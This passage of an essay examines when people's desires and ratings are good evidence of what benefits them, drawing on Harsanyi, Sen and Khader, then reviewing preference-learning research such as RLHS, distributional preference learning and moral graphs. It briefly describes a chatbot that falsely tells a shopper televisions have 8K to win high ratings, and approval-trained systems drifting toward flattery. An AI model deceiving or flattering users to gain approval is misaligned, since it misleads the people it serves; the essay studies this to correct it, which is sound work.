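A feeling can be evidence of value even if it is automatic. The man's enjoyment of the taste was presumably automatic too, and Wentworth and Lorell count it as evidence. Thirst is automatic, but it mostly comes when a body needs water. A cause discredits a feeling only if it would have produced the feeling about as often whether or not the thing was worth wanting.

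A reader of their post raised the case of a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but doesn't endorse hurting people, and so avoids it. If reward is evidence of values, his pleasure seems to show that he values hurting people, but it is more natural to say that his avoidance shows what he values. The reply is that he can explain the pleasure away. It could come from a hardwired response or from valuing other people's pain, and once he is sure he has the hardwired response, the other explanation becomes less likely.

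This is a good reply, but explaining the pleasure away can at most return him to what he thought before he felt it. If he had thought there was an even chance that he valued cruelty, he would be back at an even chance. To conclude that he doesn't value it, he needs rebutting evidence, such as how he feels when he thinks of his victims afterwards. Even if he looked carefully and found that he did value other people's pain, that wouldn't make it good to hurt them.

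People may also disagree about which signals are faulty. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television picture whose left half suddenly turns blue. Viewers assume the set is broken, because televisions often break like that, and a drug user can similarly assume the drug is interfering with her reward signals. A commenter objects that some users say a drug is awesome and mean it. The commenter thinks these users differ from a user who disowns the rush in how they feel about the idea of themselves taking the drug, and that the user who disowns it may feel bad about that idea for social reasons. If so, she is discounting one feeling because of another, and the second could be misleading too.

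### False beliefs and cravings

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wants medicine B because he thinks B is the best. Harsanyi calls this a mistaken preference and says Ron's informed preference is for A.

If a learner finds out that Ron got his idea about B from a mislabelled leaflet, it loses its reason to think that B would help him, though B might still be the right drug by luck. If it finds out that B doesn't work on his type of pneumonia, it has evidence against B itself. In both cases, Ron's wish for B is still good evidence that he wants to get well. The learner can combine that with the medical facts and suggest A, so a desire that rests on a false belief can still be very useful.

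Cravings are harder to correct. Harsanyi's smoker, Jack, has decided after much soul-searching that smoking isn't worth the risk to his health, but he seldom resists the urge to smoke. Harsanyi points out that "Jack's stronger desire" could mean the desire he feels more intensely, the one that moves him to act, or the one he would choose to have satisfied. Jack would choose to have his desire to quit satisfied, and he has asked a doctor for help, but a record of his cigarettes shows only which desire moved him to act.

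Jack's dependence on nicotine weakens the evidence from his craving, because he would crave the next cigarette whether or not it would do him any good. He would crave it even if he no longer enjoyed smoking, as with the rats whose "wanting" did not match their "liking". His decision to quit is separate evidence against smoking.

Discrediting a craving does not show that its object is bad, though the two are easy to confuse. Harsanyi also discusses terminally ill patients who become addicted to painkillers. Their dependence undercuts their cravings as thoroughly as Jack's does, but Harsanyi expects that most of them would decide on reflection to keep taking the drug. A learner that counted the addiction itself against the drug would leave them in pain. But it also couldn't assume that every patient wants relief, since Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he wanted to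 think clearly.

Desires can go wrong in a similar way without any drug. In one of Harsanyi's examples, someone who had a bad teacher meets a stranger years later and resents him because he has the same accent, perhaps without realising why. He would resent a much nicer man with that accent just as much. Other people convince themselves that they have a taste because it is fashionable, and may end up not knowing what they really like. Finding out where these attitudes came from gives us a reason to ignore them, but no reason to think that the stranger is pleasant or that the fashionable thing is bad.

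### Learning to want little

A person's lack of desire for something can be misleading evidence of what they value. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) accepts that desires have "evidential value, in some contexts", but argues that people whom society treats badly often stop desiring what they can't expect to get. A poor person's failure to want more may show only "an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment".

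Consider a woman who has never been to school and doesn't want to learn to read. Suppose that where classes are easy to attend, 80% of the people who would benefit want to go, and so do 40% of those who wouldn't. If someone there doesn't want to go, that is fairly strong evidence that she wouldn't benefit, and it lowers the probability that she would from 0.5 to 0.25. But suppose that where women have no hope of an education, only 10% of those who would benefit want one, and so do 5% of those who wouldn't. The woman's lack of interest then lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.49.

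If her neighbour does want to learn, that desire favours the classes by 2 to 1, just as it would if classes were easy to attend. So hopelessness can make the absence of a desire almost worthless as evidence without weakening the evidence from desires people still have. A learner that therefore discounted everything poor women say about education would lose its best evidence.

Philosophers call preferences like this woman's *adaptive*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that Jon Elster introduced the term, thinking of the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster considers such preferences irrational because an unconscious process forms them. The fox would have turned against the grapes however sweet they were, so his dislike is no evidence that they are sour, though they may be.

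The philosopher Serene Khader rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences must be irrational. She says that an adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that it forms in conditions that make flourishing difficult, and that the person might give it up if they examined it and their conditions improved. The bad conditions give us a reason to distrust the preference, but we need separate evidence that it conflicts with flourishing. We can test whether the preference would change, for instance by offering a woman a reading class with free childcare. The test isn't conclusive, because better conditions also shape what people want.

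Khader attributes to Sen, Martha Nussbaum and others the view that people with adaptive preferences generally fail to desire what is good for them, or don't feel entitled to it. She thinks they fail to desire only some of what is good for them. The reviewer doubts that these philosophers overlooked this. Whoever is right about them, a learner should discount the woman's indifference to reading but not everything she wants, because she may have excellent judgment about her health or her children.

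Khader also warns outsiders against finding adaptive preferences where there are none. One of her examples is a woman who risks catching HIV so as not to anger her husband. The woman is protecting her income and physical safety, so her choice doesn't show that she doesn't care about her health. It shows how she ranks the options she has, not what she would choose if she had better ones. The reviewer finds this an odd example of a trade-off, since the woman may be avoiding the more immediate danger to her life, but that would also make her choice reasonable. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. In that case there is nothing wrong with the people's desires as evidence, and outsiders discount them only out of ignorance.

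### Wanting other people to lose

Some people want others to be worse off. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research that uses "money burning" and "vendetta" games to study how willing people are to make others worse off, even at a cost to themselves. It distinguishes this kind of spite from punishing someone who has violated a social norm.

These desires needn't rest on false beliefs, so correcting people's information may not remove them. Harsanyi excludes them by leaving out all external preferences, which are roughly preferences about how other people fare, when he combines everyone's utility to judge what is best for society. If a man wants his neighbour's shop to fail, that wish gets no weight, however well informed he is.

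This also leaves out a mother's wish for her son to do well. Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives a reason to accept this omission. The total already includes the son's happiness, so adding his mother's concern for it would count that happiness more than once. Ng would still include any happiness she gets from seeing him happy.

On the evidential view, a learner doesn't have to exclude the wish of the shopkeeper's neighbour in advance. The wish may be decent evidence that he would enjoy seeing the shop fail. It is poor evidence that the failure would be good overall, because envious people want successful rivals to fail whether or not those rivals deserve it, and the shopkeeper's ruin is strong evidence against the failure being good. But if the neighbour wants the shop to close because he has seen it selling spoiled meat, his desire is evidence of something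 that matters to every customer, and a learner that had excluded it would lose that evidence.

Exclusion has the important advantage of protecting the shopkeeper however many people want him ruined. If each desire instead counted slightly in favour of his shop failing, a million of them together might seem to outweigh any harm to him. Anyone who holds the evidential view needs to explain why they don't outweigh it. Often the explanation is that all million people heard the same rumour, so their desires are not independent evidence.

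### When twenty desires count as one

Suppose twenty residents want a new footpath, and each resident's desire is 1.2 times as likely if the path would be good for the town as if it wouldn't. One such desire raises the probability that the path is good from 50% to 55%. If the twenty desires are independent, their ratios multiply:

$$1.2^{20} \approx 38$$

Odds of 38 to 1 are a probability of about 97%, so twenty weak pieces of evidence have become a strong one.

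Here, residents' desires are "independent" if, once we know how good the path is, learning that one resident wants it doesn't change how likely the next is to want it. Independent desires will still tend to go together when we don't know how good the path is, because if it is good, many people will want it for that reason.

Suppose that all twenty read the same leaflet, and that it was bound to persuade either all of them or none. Once we know that one resident wants the path, we can be certain that the other nineteen do too, whether or not the path is good. Each of those nineteen desires has a ratio of 1, so the total is still 1.2. If there were four separate leaflets with five readers each, the total would be about 2.1, or a probability of 67%.

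A resident who never saw a leaflet opposes the path, and her opposition is 1.5 times as likely if the path is bad as if it is good. If the other twenty all read one leaflet, the odds that the path is good are now 1.2 to 1.5, so it is slightly more likely to be bad than good. A learner that wrongly treated the twenty desires as independent would still favour the path by about 26 to 1.

The same mistake is worse with more people. If a million users' desires each favoured some claim by only 1.001 to 1, multiplying the ratios would produce odds with more than 430 digits. A learner could become practically certain of the claim just by counting many desires that are each hardly evidence at all.

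Harsanyi describes two common reasons why people's desires aren't independent. People tend to follow one another's example and advice, and they share a human nature. He thinks nearly everyone has much the same basic desires, for things like good health, friendship and freedom to control their own lives, because people have much the same biological and psychological needs.

A shared cause doesn't necessarily make desires bad evidence. If people want friends because of a need that friendship meets, then one person's desire for friends may be strong evidence that friendship is good for human beings. The next thousand people's desires add little to that general conclusion, though each is still evidence about the person who has it. In the leaflet example, the first desire was weak evidence, and the others added no independent evidence.

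A learner should therefore look for agreement among people whose desires have different origins. If people who grew up with different customs and follow different media all want more time with their families, an advertisement or a local fashion is less likely to explain the desire. But such agreement doesn't help detect a bias that all humans share.

### Who sets the discounts?

The learner in these examples knew how often autoplay and hopelessness each mislead people. In practice, somebody has to supply these figures, and a critic can object that whoever does so is imposing a view of what is good on everyone else.

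Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, criticizes Harsanyi's earlier work, which defined a person's "true" preferences as those he would show after due reflection and with all the relevant information. Like other critics of informed preferences, Heath asks how much reflection and information are enough. If there are reasonable and unreasonable versions of Paul, an observer who wants to see things as Paul does must first choose between them, and can only do so by the observer's own standards. Heath fears that the state would make people sell their property at "reasonable" prices and visit the dentist twice a year. He quotes Robert Andelson on the biblical Naboth, who turned down King Ahab's generous offer for his vineyard and, according to Andelson, had a right to be irrational.

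One reply is that judging a desire to be mistaken doesn't entitle anyone to override it. Harsanyi would allow us to force someone only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to that person or serious damage to innocent bystanders, though he thinks we are generally free to refuse to help, as Henrik's friend could refuse to fetch his cigarettes. A learner could conclude that Naboth ought to sell and still leave his vineyard alone.

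This answers Heath's worry about compulsion, but software can influence people without compelling them. A video app acts on its estimates whenever it selects what to show Mara first. If someone relied on a single assistant for her shopping, travel and correspondence, its refusal to help with something might stop her nearly as effectively as a ban.

Another reply is that a learner that never discounts any desire isn't neutral either. It treats Mara's desires as if autoplay hadn't affected them, and treats the woman who never went to school as if she had chosen not to read. Sen notes that better-placed people have "confident and demanding desires", so taking everyone's desires at face value favours those who have learned to expect a lot. This seems right, and it means that a learner's designer can't avoid the problem by discounting nothing. But the reply doesn't show which discounts are correct,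 and a badly chosen discount could be worse than none.

Some discounts, such as the one for autoplay, don't depend on any particular view of the good. But most desires respond to some feature of the thing desired. If Mara mostly wanted videos that made her angry, someone would have to judge whether making her angry made the videos better.

Harsanyi answers that the standard should come from the person herself. He thinks it would be morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by our value judgments, and that we have no rational grounds for using those judgments to define his real interests. On this approach, Jack can tell an assistant to ignore his cravings, and at breakfast Mara can tell her phone to give less weight to what she wants after midnight, without either of them submitting to someone else's idea of a good life.

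This is probably the best reply, but it doesn't remove the observer's influence. Harsanyi concedes that an observer can correct someone's beliefs only with the best information the observer has, which may be wrong. Different observers may therefore attribute different informed preferences to the same person. The person himself, going by the information he has, will think his informed preferences are the ones he already holds. Ron will go on asking for medicine B and deny that he "really" prefers A. There is also the question of why Mara's instructions at breakfast should take priority over what she says at midnight, when she might tell the phone to ignore what she said at breakfast.

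Khader thinks outsiders should talk with the people concerned and work out together what a flourishing life would be. That would help with Ron, who can look at the medical evidence and change his mind. She admits that some people still don't prefer to flourish, and that these are the difficult cases for her view.

A designer who worries about paternalism might let a learner undercut desires but never rebut them. The learner could treat Mara's desire under autoplay as weak evidence, but it couldn't use her regret to conclude that the videos were bad for her. However, the more the learner discounted her desires, the closer it would stay to its starting probability, which somebody also has to choose. If the designer thought short videos were nearly always a waste of time and set that probability at 0.1, Mara's desire under autoplay would raise it only to about 0.11, so the result would depend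 mostly on the designer's opinion of videos.

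## Methods for correcting preference data and their results

Choices alone can't show which desires are poor evidence of value, so any method for correcting preference data needs an assumption about which responses to trust. Some methods model people's mistakes, while others collect different data, such as ratings people give once they know how things turned out.

### Modelling known mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how a learner could infer what people want while allowing for weak self-control and false beliefs. It uses two fictional diners who like the same food. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop just before she gets there and goes in for a doughnut. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

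They model weak self-control as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 and, before discounting, Alice values a doughnut at 10 and lunch at the café at 15. When the doughnut shop is three minutes away and the café four, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to her and the lunch 15/5 = 3, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the lunch, a minute further on, only 7.5, so she now prefers the doughnut. Unlike Alice, Beth foresaw this reversal, so she took the long way round.

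The learner starts with the routes people walk. It considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, calculates how likely each is to produce those routes, and updates its probabilities. Given the numbers above, it can infer from Alice's lapse that the lunch is worth between 12.5 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she wouldn't have headed for the café, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the doughnut.

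In one test, a diner ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on a third. A model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that he preferred doughnuts. A model that also allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) also thought he preferred the café. That is hard to distinguish from an even split, though Evans and colleagues treat it as agreement with the model.

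People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. A group of 120 people who had already seen evidence that the diner liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. A group of 71 people who saw the routes without that evidence more often suggested a plain preference or a false belief, such as thinking a closed noodle shop was open.

These tests compare the learner with human observers, who could be making the same errors. There was no real diner whose preferences could be used to check the inferences, and Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority. The method also depends on a good list of biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a bias missing from the list will still distort the preferences the learner infers.

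*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to training chatbots. It adjusts β, the choice formula's measure of consistency, for each response. Some earlier methods lowered β for every response to a question that was likely to mislead raters, which also gave less weight to the raters who had avoided the mistake.

Suppose raters pick the longer of two answers 90% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. Picking the longer answer is then evidence that it is better by a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, while picking the shorter answer is evidence for that one by 4 to 1. A learner should therefore give much more weight to choices of the shorter answer. This requires both percentages, which it can't estimate without some independent way of telling which answers are better.

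### Separating impulsive choices from considered ones

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can see only what they do. The paper starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

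Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a considered self, and they treat the considered self's preferences as what the person actually wants. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever it is tempted. The considered self looks ahead, but it decides whether to stay only when the impulsive self isn't tempted.

Suppose that after each video Mara's considered self is still interested with probability *q*, and that once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it. With probability *p*, her impulsive self moves on to the next video regardless. A video is worth *v* to her while she is interested, and watching it always costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. An average session then contains 1/(1 − *q*) videos that interest her, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) that she watches purely on impulse. Her net benefit is

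$$\frac{v - W}{1 - q} \;-\; W\,\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The table shows what happens if *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Videos per session | Net benefit to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| More interesting videos | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting videos | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more tempting videos | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

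Two of the changes lengthen her sessions from 11 videos to 14, but one makes her better off and the other much worse off, so session length doesn't distinguish them. If the company kept making the videos more tempting, a session would eventually leave her worse off than not watching at all. Her considered self would foresee this and stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

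In this model, a platform should trust a user's decision to visit more than how long she stays. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) makes a similar division for single items. The considered self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. Since the algorithm gains from long engagement, a user who wants better recommendations may have to turn down items that would hold her attention.

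Both models are theoretical. Their assumptions have some support, since *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) reports that records of behaviour over-represent fast, emotional reactions. But people sometimes open an app without thinking carefully. If Mara picks up her phone by reflex, her visits are no better evidence than her swipes. Anyone who uses the model has also already decided to favour what people want when they plan ahead over what they want on impulse.

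### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can also ask people directly what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter (now X) users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

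The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18), so engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted except in politics.

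Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by taking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the twenty or so that person had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, and they had made readers happier.

However, the timeline ranked by stated preference was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. So removing impulsive choices did not remove political bias, perhaps because people endorse that bias on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced the tendency to show people their own group.

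The side effect may partly come from the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had already picked half of them for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. But the judgment that hostility is bad came from the researchers, not from the users' ratings.

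### Asking after the outcome is known

A customer needs a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on sale has it, but a chatbot tells her that two of them do. She gives the chatbot a high rating and buys one. If developers train on that rating, the chatbot will learn to make similar false claims.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose waiting for the outcome before asking for the rating. Since it would be slow, and sometimes harmful, to let people live with bad advice, they simulate the outcome:

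1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy.
2. A separate model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K.
3. The customer, or an AI system playing the customer, rates the service with that outcome in view.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these ratings in the usual way.

The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the television, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, although the chatbot will then learn some wrong lessons.

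For training, Liang and colleagues used an AI model to play the customers and simulate the outcomes, and collected 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice. They then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given in hindsight. Each person received a requirement, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

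Before people learned the outcome of their decisions, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained in hindsight. Afterwards, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something unsuitable scored −1, and a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. The average was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The researchers measured regret by offering buyers a return, and found that 64% of people regretted their decision with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

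This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in results. But shopping for a listed feature is an unusually easy case, because simulating the outcome only requires looking the feature up. To rate career advice the same way, a model would have to simulate years of someone's life, including how much she would enjoy them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

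The simulator also has to stay accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied a language model that predicted the possible results of pushing an object. Its initial estimates of the chance of a hazard were off by 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons, using the standard method for preference data, moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never happen. Training it on observed outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. Developers should therefore be wary of simulating consequences with a model that has learned from preferences.

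*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item, cancelling a booking or repeating a request. This uses real consequences, so it doesn't need a simulator. It also avoids some of the distortion caused by politeness, since people may thank a chatbot as they give up on it but won't buy something just to be polite. However, consequences arrive late, and behaviour is itself a biased signal. It is not yet known whether this works over long periods.

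*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a quicker signal, the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The model reassesses its original answer in light of the complaint, and training makes it less likely to use the words that now seem wrong. This method needs no raters, but it corrects only what the user notices. For example, a customer who wrongly believes she has bought an 8K television won't complain until she gets it home.

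### Keeping disagreement visible

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's responses but isn't in the learner's data, such as a rater's mood or the instructions she received. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students, most of whom come from rich families. These wealthier students would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poor students in the United States, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants. The hidden context in this case is family income.

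Suppose 80% of students lose 1 by reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. On average students gain 1.2, so the chatbot should mention them. But 80% of the comparisons favor silence, so the standard choice formula will score silence higher by 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives. This rule, which voting theorists call the Borda count, doesn't directly account for how much anyone gains or loses.

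More comparisons wouldn't reveal the average benefit. If the poor students gained only 1, the average would be a loss of 0.6, yet every student would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when there is hidden context.

Their own method aims to show where hidden context matters. Instead of one score for each answer, the learner estimates a spread of scores. In one version it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and assumes that

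$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, called categorical, it learns a probability for each of several possible scores. A wide spread warns the developer that people may be judging an answer by different standards.

To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on the combined data without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

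| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model became safer when the researchers scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its estimated scores, which gives a low score to an answer that is very helpful but also harmful. Estimating the spread of scores without this step did not make the model safer. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

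Caution works better for harmful answers than for deciding whether to mention the grants. If silence counts as 0 for everyone, mentioning the grants has a worst case of −1, so a cautious learner would say nothing and the poor students would lose out. If mentioning them counts as 0 instead, silence has a worst case of −10, so the same learner would mention them. Comparisons have no natural zero, so they don't determine which option should count as 0.

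Pairwise comparisons also can't always show which answer people disagree about. If 84% of raters prefer A to B, the formula fits equally well whether they disagree only about A, only about B, or about both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough quality labels for each answer, which act as fixed points for the scores.

Other recent methods describe the disagreement in more detail than a single mean and standard deviation, which can't show that one group loves an answer and another hates it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward functions that together account for people's split judgments, without knowing who made which judgment. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) learns distributions that can have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks appear more often for answers that divide human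 raters more sharply.

A learner that models disagreement accurately still doesn't know what causes it. Poor and rich students disagree because their interests differ, whereas raters of a tax answer may disagree because half of them are guessing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some responses express a stable preference, some a weak one that the question helped create, and some no preference at all. Developers should find out which kinds of response they have before deciding how to combine them, because giving weight to every side is fair to the poor students but gives the guessers too much influence.

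### Collecting values instead of choices

A developer could ask people for the reasons behind their responses. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans, who were representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how an AI system should answer one of three difficult questions. One of the three came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

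The chatbot asked what a person would pay attention to in a choice like this. A participant who began with a slogan about abortion might end up saying that he would look for more experienced people in the girl's life who could help her. The chatbot turned these answers into a card describing the value, which the participant could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues define a "value" as a set of things a person attends to in choosing because they are part of living well, and not merely because they are a means to something else.

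Participants then read short stories, written by the language model GPT-4, in which someone moves from following one value to following another. They said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm from web search that ranks a value highly if other highly ranked values lead to it.

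Most participants (89%) agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. There is also weak evidence, from one example, that the method can find relevant experience. In the interviews about abortion, women who had considered having an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" more often than any other value. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. If this pattern holds for other values, it would be an advantage over ordinary voting.

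The stories are a weak point because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could measure this effect by giving other participants a story that presents the reverse change as a gain in wisdom.

Klingefjord and colleagues also found that participants endorsed values from other questions about as often as values from their own question (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards were general enough to sound good for any question.

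People's interview answers also haven't been through the kind of correction Railton describes. Mara might sincerely tell the interviewer that she values great literature and then find her novel dull. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on a moral graph when they published the paper, so they didn't know whether people would be happy with such a model's advice.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more general argument for this approach in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). Like Spizzirri, they point out that a choice doesn't show the reason behind it. And like the critics of informed preferences, they think that screening out preferences that come from addiction or ignorance takes judgments that preferences themselves can't supply.

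Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value, much as grammar sets rules for what can count as a sentence. One possible rule excludes aims that are only a means to something else, such as getting rich. Their main example is the moral graph. The approach also relies on judgments from outside the preference data, since somebody has to write the rules, but the rules are explicit, so people can inspect and dispute them. Edelman and colleagues describe such models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

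### Which responses to trust, and how people fared

One method would correct the data from Mara's evening of forty-one videos for temptation, another would use her answers to questions about each video, and a third would use her rating of the app after she gets her exam results.

| Work | Responses it trusts most | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Choices, after allowing for listed mistakes | Agreement with people's guesses about fictional diners |
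| Kleinberg and colleagues | Considered decisions, such as whether to visit | Nothing outside the model |
| Milli and colleagues | What people say about each item | Feelings that people reported after reading |
| Liang and colleagues | Ratings given once the outcome is known | Whether purchases met a requirement, the price paid, and regret |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Responses that hold up across different standards | Safety on trick prompts and agreement with raters |
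| Klingefjord and colleagues | Considered judgments about which value is wiser | Whether participants found the process fair |

Only Liang and colleagues tested a correction against something close to how people fared. Their main result depends on facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution, not on anyone's opinion of the chatbot, so it doesn't just replace one preference with another. The experiment shows that hindsight helped people get what they were looking for, but because the researchers had told them what to look for, it couldn't show whether that was worth having.

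The feelings that Milli and colleagues recorded are also part of people's well-being, though a very brief part. Nobody used the feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. Participants said how each tweet made them feel shortly before saying whether they wanted more like it, so it isn't surprising that they wanted more of the tweets that had made them happier.

Edelman and colleagues propose that an AI intermediary act for thousands of customers and pay each company according to how much the company has helped them flourish. They say that how to measure flourishing in a way that companies can't game is still an open question.

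Experiments can already measure some of what matters. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which researchers got people to give up social media and found that they seemed no less happy, and in some cases happier. Milli and colleagues cite a study that followed Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how hostile they felt towards the other political side. Researchers could test the methods in this section in a similar trial by giving students versions of Mara's app that rank videos differently, and comparing their sleep and exam marks at the end of term.

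## What happens when the learner influences the desires it learns from

A system that learns from people's approval also helps to produce that approval. Mara's app selects her videos, records how she responds and adjusts what it selects next, so her responses depend partly on what the app has shown her. Learning can go wrong through selection, when training for approval finds outputs that people rate more highly than they deserve. It can also go wrong through influence, when the system changes what people want and then counts their new wants as evidence of value.

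### Why the best-rated answers disappoint

Suppose a chatbot writes many answers to a question, and the approval each one gets is its value plus an error:

$$a = v + e$$

Value and error are independent, both average zero and both follow a normal distribution. The expected value of an answer with approval *a* is then

$$E[\,v \mid a\,] = \frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v) + \text{Var}(e)} \times a$$

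If value and error have the same variance, the fraction is a half, so an answer that scores 3 above average has an expected value 1.5 above average. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the fraction is a fifth, and the expected value is 0.6 above average.

This happens even if no rater is biased. An answer can score 3 because it is very good, because rating error raised its score, or both, so a system that looks for high scores finds favorable errors along with quality. Noise also makes high scores easier to find. If value has a variance of 1, about one answer in 59 scores at least 3 when the error variance is also 1, and about one in 11 does when the error variance is 4.

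In this example the top-scoring answer still has the highest expected value, though that value is lower than its score. This can change when scores are more reliable for some kinds of answer than for others. Suppose a plain answer scores 2 and an eloquent one scores 3, but the variance of the error is four times the variance of value for eloquent answers and equal to it for plain ones. The plain answer then has an expected value of 1 and the eloquent one 0.6, but training for approval favours the eloquent one.

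Flattery can be worse still, because the error it adds isn't random. If praising the user raised every answer's approval by 1 and lowered its value by 0.2, a system trained only for approval would end up praising everyone.

### How much raters favour flattery

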